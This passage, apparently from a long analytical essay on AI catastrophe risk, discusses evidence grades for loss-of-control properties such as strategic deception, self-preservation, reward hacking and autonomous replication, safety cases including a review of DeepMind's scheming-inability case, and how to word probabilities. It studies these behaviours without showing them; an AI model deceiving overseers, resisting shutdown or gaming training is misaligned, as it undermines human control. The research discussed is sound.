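| Persuasion | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores behaviour) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
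| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues also describe loss of control as a whole as "weakly plausible". This is a grade and not a probability. One person who puts the chance of losing control at 1% and another who puts it at 60% could both accept it, because they might disagree about theoretical arguments that the grade doesn't cover. ("Plausibility" also has a technical meaning in one mathematical theory of belief, which is unrelated.)

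The scale is coarse. Strategic deception, which has six studies in favour, gets the same grade as goal misgeneralisation, which has one. It is also hard to tell how well the raters agreed, because about 79% of their individual marks were "caution". By my calculation from their published marks, pairs of raters gave the same mark about 73% of the time, but they would have matched about 64% of the time by chance.

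Autonomous replication is graded "speculative" because two studies with identical marks conflict. One found that AI systems could copy themselves in a few complete scenarios. The other tested many of the separate skills involved and found that models fell short. Both could be right, since a system might copy itself in a simple set-up and still be unable to acquire money and computers or avoid detection. But a reader who sees only the grade can't tell whether the studies conflict or are all poor.

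The result for situational awareness depends most on how a rater grades each study. The strongest evidence against the property comes from a Google DeepMind study, the only one of the 19 to earn a "highly" grade in either direction. Two studies graded "weakly plausible" lower the overall grade to "weakly implausible". If a stricter rater dismissed both as speculative, the overall grade would become "highly implausible", even though the evidence against the property had not improved.

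The DeepMind study's grade was also close, because each of its two "reasonable" marks passed by only two votes to one. If one rater in the majority had chosen "caution" instead, the study would have been graded "weakly implausible". Three weak studies would then have been against the property and two for it, which might count as a roughly even split and make the property "speculative".

### What the grades leave out

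The studies cover models released up to mid-2025. A finding that models lack an ability can go out of date with the next release, so the negative results on situational awareness and replication most need repeating. A good demonstration that an AI system can deceive people remains evidence of what AI can do even after better models appear.

Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than null ones. They argue that this bias supports their caution, since they reached only "weakly plausible" even with a selection tilted towards positive results. That is a fair reason to doubt that a fuller selection would raise the grade, but a fuller selection might lower it. Persuasion, reward hacking and self-preservation each have two studies in favour and none against, so two competent studies with negative results on any one of them would lower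 its grade to "speculative".

The team also has no model of how the properties combine. For example, a system might need situational awareness to deceive its testers, so the two together could be much more dangerous than either alone. The overall grade of "weakly plausible" only summarises the grades for the separate properties, and nobody can multiply those grades as Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities.

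None of the 19 studies earned a "reasonable" mark for external validity. Uuk and colleagues suspect there is a limit to how realistic a responsible test can be. For example, a fully realistic test of autonomous replication might mean giving a model money and internet access and letting it try to spread.

However, this ceiling doesn't prevent a high grade under the team's rules, which require only "reasonable" marks for construct and content validity. The DeepMind study received its grade with such marks. Every study that found a dangerous property fell short on content validity. Researchers can sometimes improve content validity without taking more risk, for example by testing more kinds of deception.

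### Confidence in a safety case

A company deciding whether to release a model can combine many pieces of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied how much confidence such an argument deserves. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to a hypothetical case about cyberattacks.

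The top claim is that releasing the AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The argument divides this into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. One smaller claim is that if criminals use the system for a new kind of attack, the company will detect the attack and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on three further claims: monitoring will detect the attack within one day, staff will update the safety case within five more, and the company will shut the system down within another day. The evidence for the last claim is a successful shutdown drill.

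A defeater is a reason to think part of the argument might fail. It can challenge a claim directly, as when past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. It can challenge the quality of the evidence, as when nobody kept proper records of the drill. It can also challenge the step from evidence to claim. For example, a successful drill doesn't show that managers would shut down a profitable system under commercial pressure.

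Developers are poorly placed to find defeaters in their own arguments, because they usually want to show that the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning outsiders to find flaws.

The developer can then refute a defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept a minor doubt as a known risk. Until the developer does one of these, Assurance 2.0 treats the affected claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported. An unsupported claim may still be true, but the argument gives no adequate reason to believe it.

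One defeater can limit confidence in the whole argument. In a simplified version of the example, suppose that the three claims are independent and that the record of unnoticed attacks leaves only a 60% chance that monitoring will work as claimed.

| Claim | At first | After improving the other two claims | After also resolving the defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 60% | 60% | 99% |
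| Safety case updated within five days | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Shutdown within one day | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| **All three hold** | **43%** | **59%** | **97%** |

The chance that all three claims hold can't exceed 60% until the company deals with the defeater, however much work it does on the other two claims. This is true even if the claims aren't independent, because the chance that all three hold can't be higher than the chance that the least likely one does.

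The 60% limit applies only to this argument. The company might still meet the seven-day deadline if detection took two days and the update took only three. A developer can also build a second argument that doesn't rely on the doubtful claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes combining alternative arguments to make a case depend on fewer assumptions. If the first argument has a 59% chance of succeeding and an independent one has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 79%.

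### The trouble with one number

Even without a serious defeater, the calculated confidence in a realistic safety case can be very low. Barrett and colleagues add four assumptions in their version of the example, including that the shutdown drill was realistic. Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 60% to 90% for the seven parts gives only 17%. A more cautious method, which subtracts the doubt about every part from 100%, gives zero. To reach 95% overall, each of the seven parts would need a probability of about 99.3%, and a complete safety case would have many more parts.

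As with Carlsmith's premises, a long chain of claims can push the result too low, but in a safety case this makes *safety* look too unlikely. Adding a relevant claim that the developer had taken for granted lowers the result, so a thorough argument can score worse than a careless one.

Safety engineers are mostly sceptical of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are more useful for comparisons than as absolute measures of confidence. In their example, refuting the defeater about detection would raise the total from 17% to 25%, while refuting the one about shutdown would raise it only to 20%. Other things being equal, the developer should therefore work on detection first.

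Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities of the individual claims by using language models in a Delphi process, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. They created 50 simulated experts from one small OpenAI model, gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst, and ran up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the simulated panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters.

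That result is weaker than it sounds. If 40% of the events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell which events were more likely. The simulated experts also had the same training, so they were closer to one expert answering 50 times than to 50 independent experts.

The panel estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters was correct, and seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%. Repeated runs gave similar results, but a process can make the same mistake every time. The approach might work better with newer models, but Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to remain involved for now.

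In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a six-person team led by Stephen Barrett applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case published by Google DeepMind. The team had less access to DeepMind than METR has had to Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports. DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because that would take both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert, and the model had failed tests of these abilities.

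The reviewers questioned whether severe harm requires so much stealth. They cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. Their other example, a trading firm's $460 million loss, is less convincing because it falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. They found so many unresolved defeaters that they didn't try to estimate confidence in the top claim. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on a release or had only published it as research, and the reviewers held it to the stricter standard.

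DeepMind's safety case relied on the same tests that led Uuk and colleagues to grade situational awareness "highly implausible". The reviewers thought these tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model didn't reliably show the specific behaviours tested, but only weak support to the broader claim that it lacked the situational awareness that would matter in real use. An evidence grade therefore means little without the exact claim the evidence is supposed to support.

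### Risks that are hard to test

Evidence grades could make some dangers look smaller than they are. Uuk and colleagues warn that loss of control may always seem less well supported than risks with simpler causes, even if it is just as dangerous. They want regulators to adjust how much evidence they expect to the kind of risk instead of applying one threshold to all risks.

The problem is clearest for rare harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much a test with no failures should reassure a tester. Suppose the tester thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that an unsafe model would produce harmful answers twice as often as a safe one. The model then answers 520 test prompts without a harmful answer.

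| Rate of harmful answers if unsafe | Rate if safe | Chance that the model is unsafe, after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 49.9% |

A perfect record is strong evidence about common harms but almost no evidence about rare ones. A good record can also mislead when failures are not very rare. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would complete nine flights safely about 39% of the time.

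A strict evidence requirement can also keep a risk from being considered at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer's framework that covers only risks for which someone can define "simulatable threat scenarios". The framework leaves out loss of control without explaining why. The testing requirement may not be the reason, but a rule like this would tend to exclude the risks that are hardest to simulate. Companies also control much of the evidence. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users.

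The main objection to lowering the standard of evidence is that it would let in weak claims. Almost anyone with a frightening theory can say it is too dangerous or too difficult to test, and society can't prepare for every imaginable disaster. Research on AI deception has already drawn this criticism. Uuk and colleagues cite a paper in which Summerfield and others compare this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Summerfield and others warn that researchers in both fields risk reading human-like thinking into behaviour that has a simpler explanation. If graders excused such studies from proper controls because the subject was important, a high grade would no longer mean much.

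The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Casper and colleagues criticise other researchers for demanding strong evidence, but those researchers demanded it for "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to delay limits on what developers may do with AI, but they see it as a reason to introduce rules on testing and documentation sooner. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly treats inconclusive evidence as a reason to consider policies that would produce more evidence. It places loss of control among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence", alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks.

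It is probably best to grade every study by the same standard, but also to record the highest grade that any responsible study could have earned. A grade of "speculative" can mean that researchers ran the best tests available and found little, or that nobody can safely run a good test. Neither case justifies a higher grade, but only the first is a reason to worry less.

Better tests can also make some risks easier to assess. Kaur gives the example of a test that flags 90% of unsafe models but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If a model had a 50% chance of being unsafe beforehand, passing this test once would reduce that to 10%. If ordinary prompts produced harm once in 1,000 tries from an unsafe model and once in 2,000 from a safe one, it would take about 4,400 harmless answers to reach the same 10%.

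## Which words and numbers convey confidence without being misread?

After judging a likelihood and grading the evidence, an analyst still has to explain both to other people. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who was helping to write such estimates, had about 65% in mind, but the official and his colleagues had assumed something much lower.

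Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Some thought an attack would probably happen and others thought it probably wouldn't. A vague phrase can help a committee agree because it hides what the members disagree about.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that gave numerical odds for five phrases. "Almost certainly not", for instance, meant about 7%, give or take 5 percentage points. Kent wanted to reserve "possible", without a modifier, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Colleagues he called "poets" objected that the table gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. He agreed with them that many readers would miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expressed it.

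### Three official scales

Official bodies eventually adopted fixed vocabularies. American intelligence agencies follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has a third set of terms, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues defined in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

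| ICD 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
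| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

A 15% risk is "very unlikely" in an American intelligence report but only "unlikely" in a climate report. The IPCC's bands overlap, so everything that is "very unlikely" is also "unlikely". The British bands have gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 7% has no exact term for it. The British term "realistic possibility" is also close to the phrase that caused the confusion in 1951. A minister who reads that there is a realistic possibility of losing control of an AI system might well think the chance is 5%, but the British yardstick puts it at 40% or more.

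### Keeping confidence apart from likelihood

All three systems treat confidence as a separate judgement from likelihood. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers can confuse the two. For example, a hurried reader could take "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean that an attack is improbable, when the writer means that an attack is probable but the evidence is weak.

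British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. The UK government says that confidence can also show how easily a judgement could change, which is close to the philosopher Brian Skyrms's idea of resilience.

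A confidence level is of little use unless it is explained. A paper from National Intelligence University lists intelligence estimates with unexplained confidence language, including the flawed American estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes from October 2002, which preceded the Iraq War.

IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". These levels aren't probabilities, so "medium confidence" doesn't mean 50%. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to report only those two ratings. They also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

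An author who applied these rules strictly to AI catastrophes would probably give no likelihood. The experiments on loss of control are few and unrealistic, and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave extinction about eight times the probability that the superforecasters did. "Limited evidence, low agreement" accurately describes that situation, but a minister couldn't learn from it whether the risk is closer to one in twenty or one in a million. A British analyst could give a likelihood and rate the confidence in it as low, which is more useful provided the reader notices the rating.

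Part of the IPCC approach does suit AI well. When one finding depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest assessing the cause and the effect separately. For example, an author could be fairly confident about what would happen if a company lost control of a superintelligent system but have little idea whether any company will build one.

### Where the scales run out

These scales work best for events of middling probability, but most forecasts of AI catastrophe are much lower. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard showing the median forecast of four leading AI models. The table translates some of those forecasts, and one from the institute's expert panel, into official language. All concern an AI-caused catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity or more.

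| Forecast | ICD 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% within 12 months (AI models) | Below the scale | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 0.47% by the end of 2030 (AI models) | Below the scale | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 2% by 2050 (expert panel) | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Very unlikely |
| 6% by 2050 (AI models) | Very unlikely | Between two bands | Very unlikely |
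| 12.3% by 2100 (AI models) | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |

The forecasts in the top two rows differ by a factor of 47, but each scale treats them alike. Each scale also treats 0.3% and 0.003% alike. For most intelligence questions this doesn't matter, because a reader would ignore both. But for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, a 0.3% chance implies 2.4 million expected deaths and a 0.003% chance implies 24,000.

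Emergency planners already make finer distinctions. According to a government document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials generally include a risk in the national security risk assessment only if there is evidence that it has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year or, for an attack, credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability. The 1 in 100,000 threshold is 5,000 times smaller than the top of the yardstick's "remote chance" band.

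One solution would be to add terms for rarer events. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, suggest that some words may have to be reserved for ranges such as 0–5% or even 0–1%, though they warn that readers may struggle to remember more than seven terms. Readers also tend to overestimate the probabilities that such words describe. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people took "rare" to mean a risk of about 10% on average. Readers would probably overestimate a new word for 0.01% too, unless the number appeared next to it.

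### How readers interpret the terms

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether numbers help readers interpret probability terms. They asked 223 people from a university community to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities its authors had in mind. Some participants saw only the words, some could also open a table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

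A later study repeated the test with almost 11,000 people, in 24 countries according to Fordham University. They read eight IPCC sentences, either with the table of definitions or with the numbers in the sentence itself. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised the results. Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ICD 203's terms, using sentences from American intelligence reports. About half of their 924 participants were Australian.

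| Study | What it measured | Numbers absent or in a separate table | Numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues, 223 people | Median interpretation of "very unlikely" (officially under 10%) | 33% | 17% |
| Study summarised by Budescu, almost 11,000 people | Estimates for "very unlikely" that fell within the official range | 16% | 32% |
| Wintle and colleagues, 924 people | Average overlap between readers' ranges and ICD 203's | 32% with no numbers, 39% with a separate table | 66% |

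The overlap in the last row compares a reader's range with the official one. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of about 53%.

Putting definitions in a separate table does little good, partly because many people never look at it. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, only 47% of the participants who could open the table ever did. Putting the numbers in the sentence itself works much better, but in the largest study about two-thirds of the estimates for "very unlikely" were still outside the official range.

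In the smallest study, the researchers rewrote four sentences to balance the terms, and some became awkward double negatives, such as one saying it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. These could have confused people, but Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives probably don't explain the result.

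Readers understood the American ICD 203 terms better than the IPCC's. With numbers beside the words, 82% of readers' best estimates fell within the ICD 203 range, compared with 30% in a similar test of the IPCC terms. Wintle and colleagues attribute the difference partly to confusing overlaps between the IPCC's ranges. The ICD 203 range for "very unlikely" may also be closer to what people ordinarily mean by it.

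Budescu therefore wants to move the IPCC's thresholds towards ordinary usage. In a reanalysis of British and Australian answers, about 40% matched definitions based on ordinary usage, compared with 26% for the official ones. The change would help with most climate findings but make the scale even less suitable for catastrophes. People use extreme terms for fairly moderate probabilities, so matching their usage would make the terms even worse at distinguishing very small probabilities, which have to be stated as numbers.

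None of these experiments used a term for anything rarer than "very unlikely" in a sentence, so they don't show how people would read "0.3%". Very small numbers probably cause additional problems. When members of the public estimated the risk of extinction, their median answer was 750,000 times higher when they answered in percentages than when they used the form "1 in X". Writing "0.3%, or 3 in 1,000" at least gives readers two ways to understand the figure.

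### What "unlikely" implies besides a probability

Two phrases can convey the same odds but leave different impressions. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 people for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, 802 British participants each read a single IPCC projection about global warming reaching 3°C and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it.

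| Wording | Average number of scientists thought to agree |
|---|---|
| "It is unlikely" that warming will reach 3°C | 42 |
| "There is a small probability" that it will | 59 |
| "There is a 10–33% probability" that it will | 62 |
| "It is likely" that it will not | 40 |

People in another of the experiments gave "unlikely" and "a small probability" similar values, 19% and 15% on average, so a difference in the odds can't explain the gap. "Unlikely" directs attention to reasons why something won't happen, and people often use the word to contradict someone else. Someone who reads "AI is unlikely to cause human extinction" may therefore think that experts are arguing about it, while someone who reads "there is a small chance that AI will cause human extinction" may think that experts have found a real danger.

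The effect may be weaker for AI. In the climate experiments, it shrank or disappeared when a projection went beyond what participants expected, as human extinction would for many people. Participants were also about equally concerned whichever of the four statements they read.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Developers and scientists may worry that readers will trust them less if they admit doubt, and the evidence on this is mixed. Juanchich and colleagues cite studies in which people who admitted uncertainty seemed less competent, and others in which admitting it increased trust in scientists. One study they cite found that openness about the drawbacks of Covid-19 vaccines made people less willing to accept the vaccines but raised trust. Similarly, an AI developer's honest account of the gaps in its safety evidence might persuade fewer people that a model is safe but make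 the company more credible.

The 3°C experiment is somewhat reassuring about ranges. Participants who saw "10–33%" believed that more scientists agreed than participants who saw "unlikely" did. However, perceived agreement isn't the same as trust, and every participant saw some form of uncertainty, so the experiment can't show what is lost by admitting uncertainty at all.

Institutions can get used to numbers too. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put figures beside its verbal judgements from 2004 to 2011, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first because they thought the figures would look like scientific measurements. They later got used to the figures and paid more attention to the judgements behind them.

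### How AI assessments word their doubts

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), published in February, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. It draws on more than 100 experts to summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

Where experts disagree, the *International AI safety report 2026* often describes both views. Computer Weekly reports that, on jobs, it describes some experts as expecting new jobs to offset the losses, while others argue that widespread use of AI would significantly reduce employment and wages. It also attributes the difficulty of predicting AI's effects to "unpredictable technical breakthroughs, shifting economic conditions and varied institutional responses". On the pace of progress, it outlines several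 paths to 2030, in which AI "could slow or plateau" or continue to advance (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026).

Describing both camps avoids the false agreement that Kent uncovered. But "some expect" and "others argue" could describe an even split or a 95 to 5 split, and they don't show how sure either side is. The IPCC's agreement ratings would add a little information. The spread of the experts' individual estimates would add much more, and it might be easier to obtain than a single figure that experts from so many countries could all accept.

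The word "could" is harmless if authors use it as Kent used "possible", for an important outcome whose odds they can't estimate. But it doesn't help a government decide which path to prepare for first. Kent also warned that readers pay less attention to the word if writers apply it to many minor possibilities.

When a developer such as Anthropic rates a risk as "low" without giving a range, it leaves out even more, and readers have to guess the range. In one of the climate experiments, British participants took "the likelihood is low" to mean 17.7% on average. A company would hardly describe a 17.7% chance of catastrophe as low, so readers who interpret its rating that way will probably be wrong by a large factor.

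Without a range, nobody outside the company can tell whether a change from "very low" to "low" means the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold. Nobody can compare one company's "low" with another's, or later score the judgement for accuracy. Anthropic's definition of risk also combines the probability of harm with its size, so a percentage alone wouldn't be enough. The company would have to estimate, for example, the probability that a harm causing more than a stated number of deaths will occur within a year.

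A range can be as wide as the evidence requires. A developer that writes "between 0.01% and 1%" claims very little precision and still tells readers much more than it would by writing "low". People usually defend adjectives by saying that numbers look more precise than the evidence allows. The UK government gives this reason for using words in intelligence reports, but it also publishes the range each word stands for.

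### How Amodei's 25% became a chance of extinction

Even a clear number can mislead when people repeat it without the exact outcome it referred to. Axios quoted Dario Amodei as giving a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that doesn't name extinction. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that he had estimated a 25% chance of "human extinction" within the next few decades.

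The institute linked this claim to a September 2025 Axios article whose URL calls the figure his "p-doom". The meaning may have changed because that shorthand is ambiguous. The institute carefully defines the outcomes in its own surveys, so its slip shows how easily the meaning of a figure can change.

The change exaggerates how far Amodei disagrees with other forecasters. The institute contrasted the 25% with its expert panel's 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. If Amodei thought, for example, that a fifth of the very bad outcomes would involve extinction, his figure for extinction would be 5%. He may think the share is higher or lower, but the quotation doesn't include one. Anyone who repeats the figure should keep his wording for the outcome, however vague, because a more precise term would be a guess about what he meant.

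### Rewriting a vague claim

The sentence "AI could cause a catastrophe in the coming decades, but experts think this is very unlikely" doesn't define the catastrophe, the decades or the experts. "Very unlikely" could mean anything from almost zero to 20%, and nothing in the sentence indicates how good the evidence is.

Four published forecasts of nearly the same outcome can supply what is missing. In 2022 the superforecasters' median for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 0.73% and the AI experts' was 5%. The expert panel's median in mid-2026 was 2%. The highest forecast from the four AI models on the institute's dashboard was 7.5%. The IPCC's "very unlikely" covers all four figures and the yardstick's "remote chance" covers three, so official terms would hide the differences between them. The statement below therefore gives the numbers, with its only verbal label, "small chance", beside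 them. Following ODNI, it puts likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. It also names an event that would prompt an early review.

> There is a small chance, roughly 0.7% to 7.5% (between 1 in 140 and 1 in 13), that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before the end of 2050. This estimate includes AI systems that nobody has built yet and assumes no particular government policy. Confidence in it is low. The range comes from forecasts made between 2022 and September 2026 by superforecasters, AI experts, a broader expert panel and AI models. These groups disagree widely, none of them has a track record on events of this kind, and the true risk could lie outside the range. The next review is due on 30 June 2027, or immediately if AI causes a disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

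## Should these risks be stated as probabilities at all?

Anyone who says AI has a 0.7% to 7.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050 assumes that percentages are a sensible way to describe such a risk. Some researchers reject that assumption, at least for government policy. Others defend it, and a third group would keep the percentages but measure ignorance separately.

### The case against using them in policy

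In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are concerned with how governments use forecasts of extinction. They don't object to people making such forecasts for research or private decisions. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would burden people who may not believe in the danger.

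A forecaster could try to justify a probability by pointing to past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

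A good theory could replace past cases as the basis for a probability. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones happen. They can also calculate what size would cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technological progress and governance, for which nobody has a comparable model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes existential risk seriously, also says that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

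The remaining reason to trust such a probability is the forecaster's track record. But if someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because the two subjects have so little in common. Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate how poorly scores measure skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same except that they never go below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. For a 95% chance that the better forecaster gets the better score, they would need about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score and about a hundred million under another common rule.

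Those figures overstate the problem. Most of the noise arises because the forecasters answer different questions, and only about 1% of the questions help distinguish between them. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough to tell the forecasters apart. But nobody has a thousand questions about events comparable to an AI catastrophe, so the argument about track records is mostly the same as the argument that there is no reference class.

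Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because of who goes into the field. They set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks governments have an equally strong duty to protect people from disasters could reject it without disputing any of the evidence.

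They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be sure that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. This objection seems right, and it means that the unreliability of the probabilities is no argument for leaving AI development unrestricted.

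Another commenter asked which precautions people assume when they state a p(doom). If astronomers were certain that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be almost zero, but people would still need to deflect asteroids. The commenter thought this made probabilities useless for AI, because companies make their products controllable anyway and nobody can say what "no precautions" would mean. But a government doesn't need that baseline, because it can ask for the probability of catastrophe under each policy it is considering.

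### The case for numbers

The two sides largely agree that unique events can have probabilities, so they are closer than the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay suggests. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends that view. He accepts that the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence, as with Keynes's two urns, but says that anyone who wants to know how much can ask. The same verbal answer can also rest on different amounts of evidence. A philosopher who has studied religion for a lifetime and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds can both say "I'm not sure" when asked if God exists.

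Stating probabilities can also expose disagreements that words hide. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to argue that experts turn vague fears into numbers, which officials then turn back into vague feelings. But they also say they would call someone a techno-optimist only if that person's p(doom) were about a thousandth of Khan's. Her number made it clear that she and they meant very different things by the word.

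People can track numbers over time, too. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, gives the example of a question on Metaculus, the forecasting website where she worked, about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The combined forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while news articles conflicted. Russia invaded on 24 February. That record is useful because the outcome was known within weeks. If the average estimate of extinction risk doubled, it would be much harder to tell whether the forecasters had learned something or were following a trend.

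Stating numbers also makes mistakes easier to catch. Hickman describes an imaginary sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI helps shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman doesn't mention the inconsistency, but it would have been almost impossible to spot if the sceptic had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried".

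Defenders sometimes add that every decision implies a probability anyway, but a decision may imply only an upper or lower limit. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $1 trillion loss. A government that cares only about expected costs should buy it if the chance of the loss is above 0.1%, so refusing implies a lower estimate. That estimate could be 0.09% or one in a billion. A real government might also refuse because it doubts the safeguard would work or thinks it unfair to the people who would pay.

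A probability can be worth publishing as a clear record of what someone thinks, even if it is too weak a reason to restrict what other people do.

### A die with three unseen faces

A single probability doesn't show how much its author knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes using Dempster–Shafer theory to report ignorance separately.

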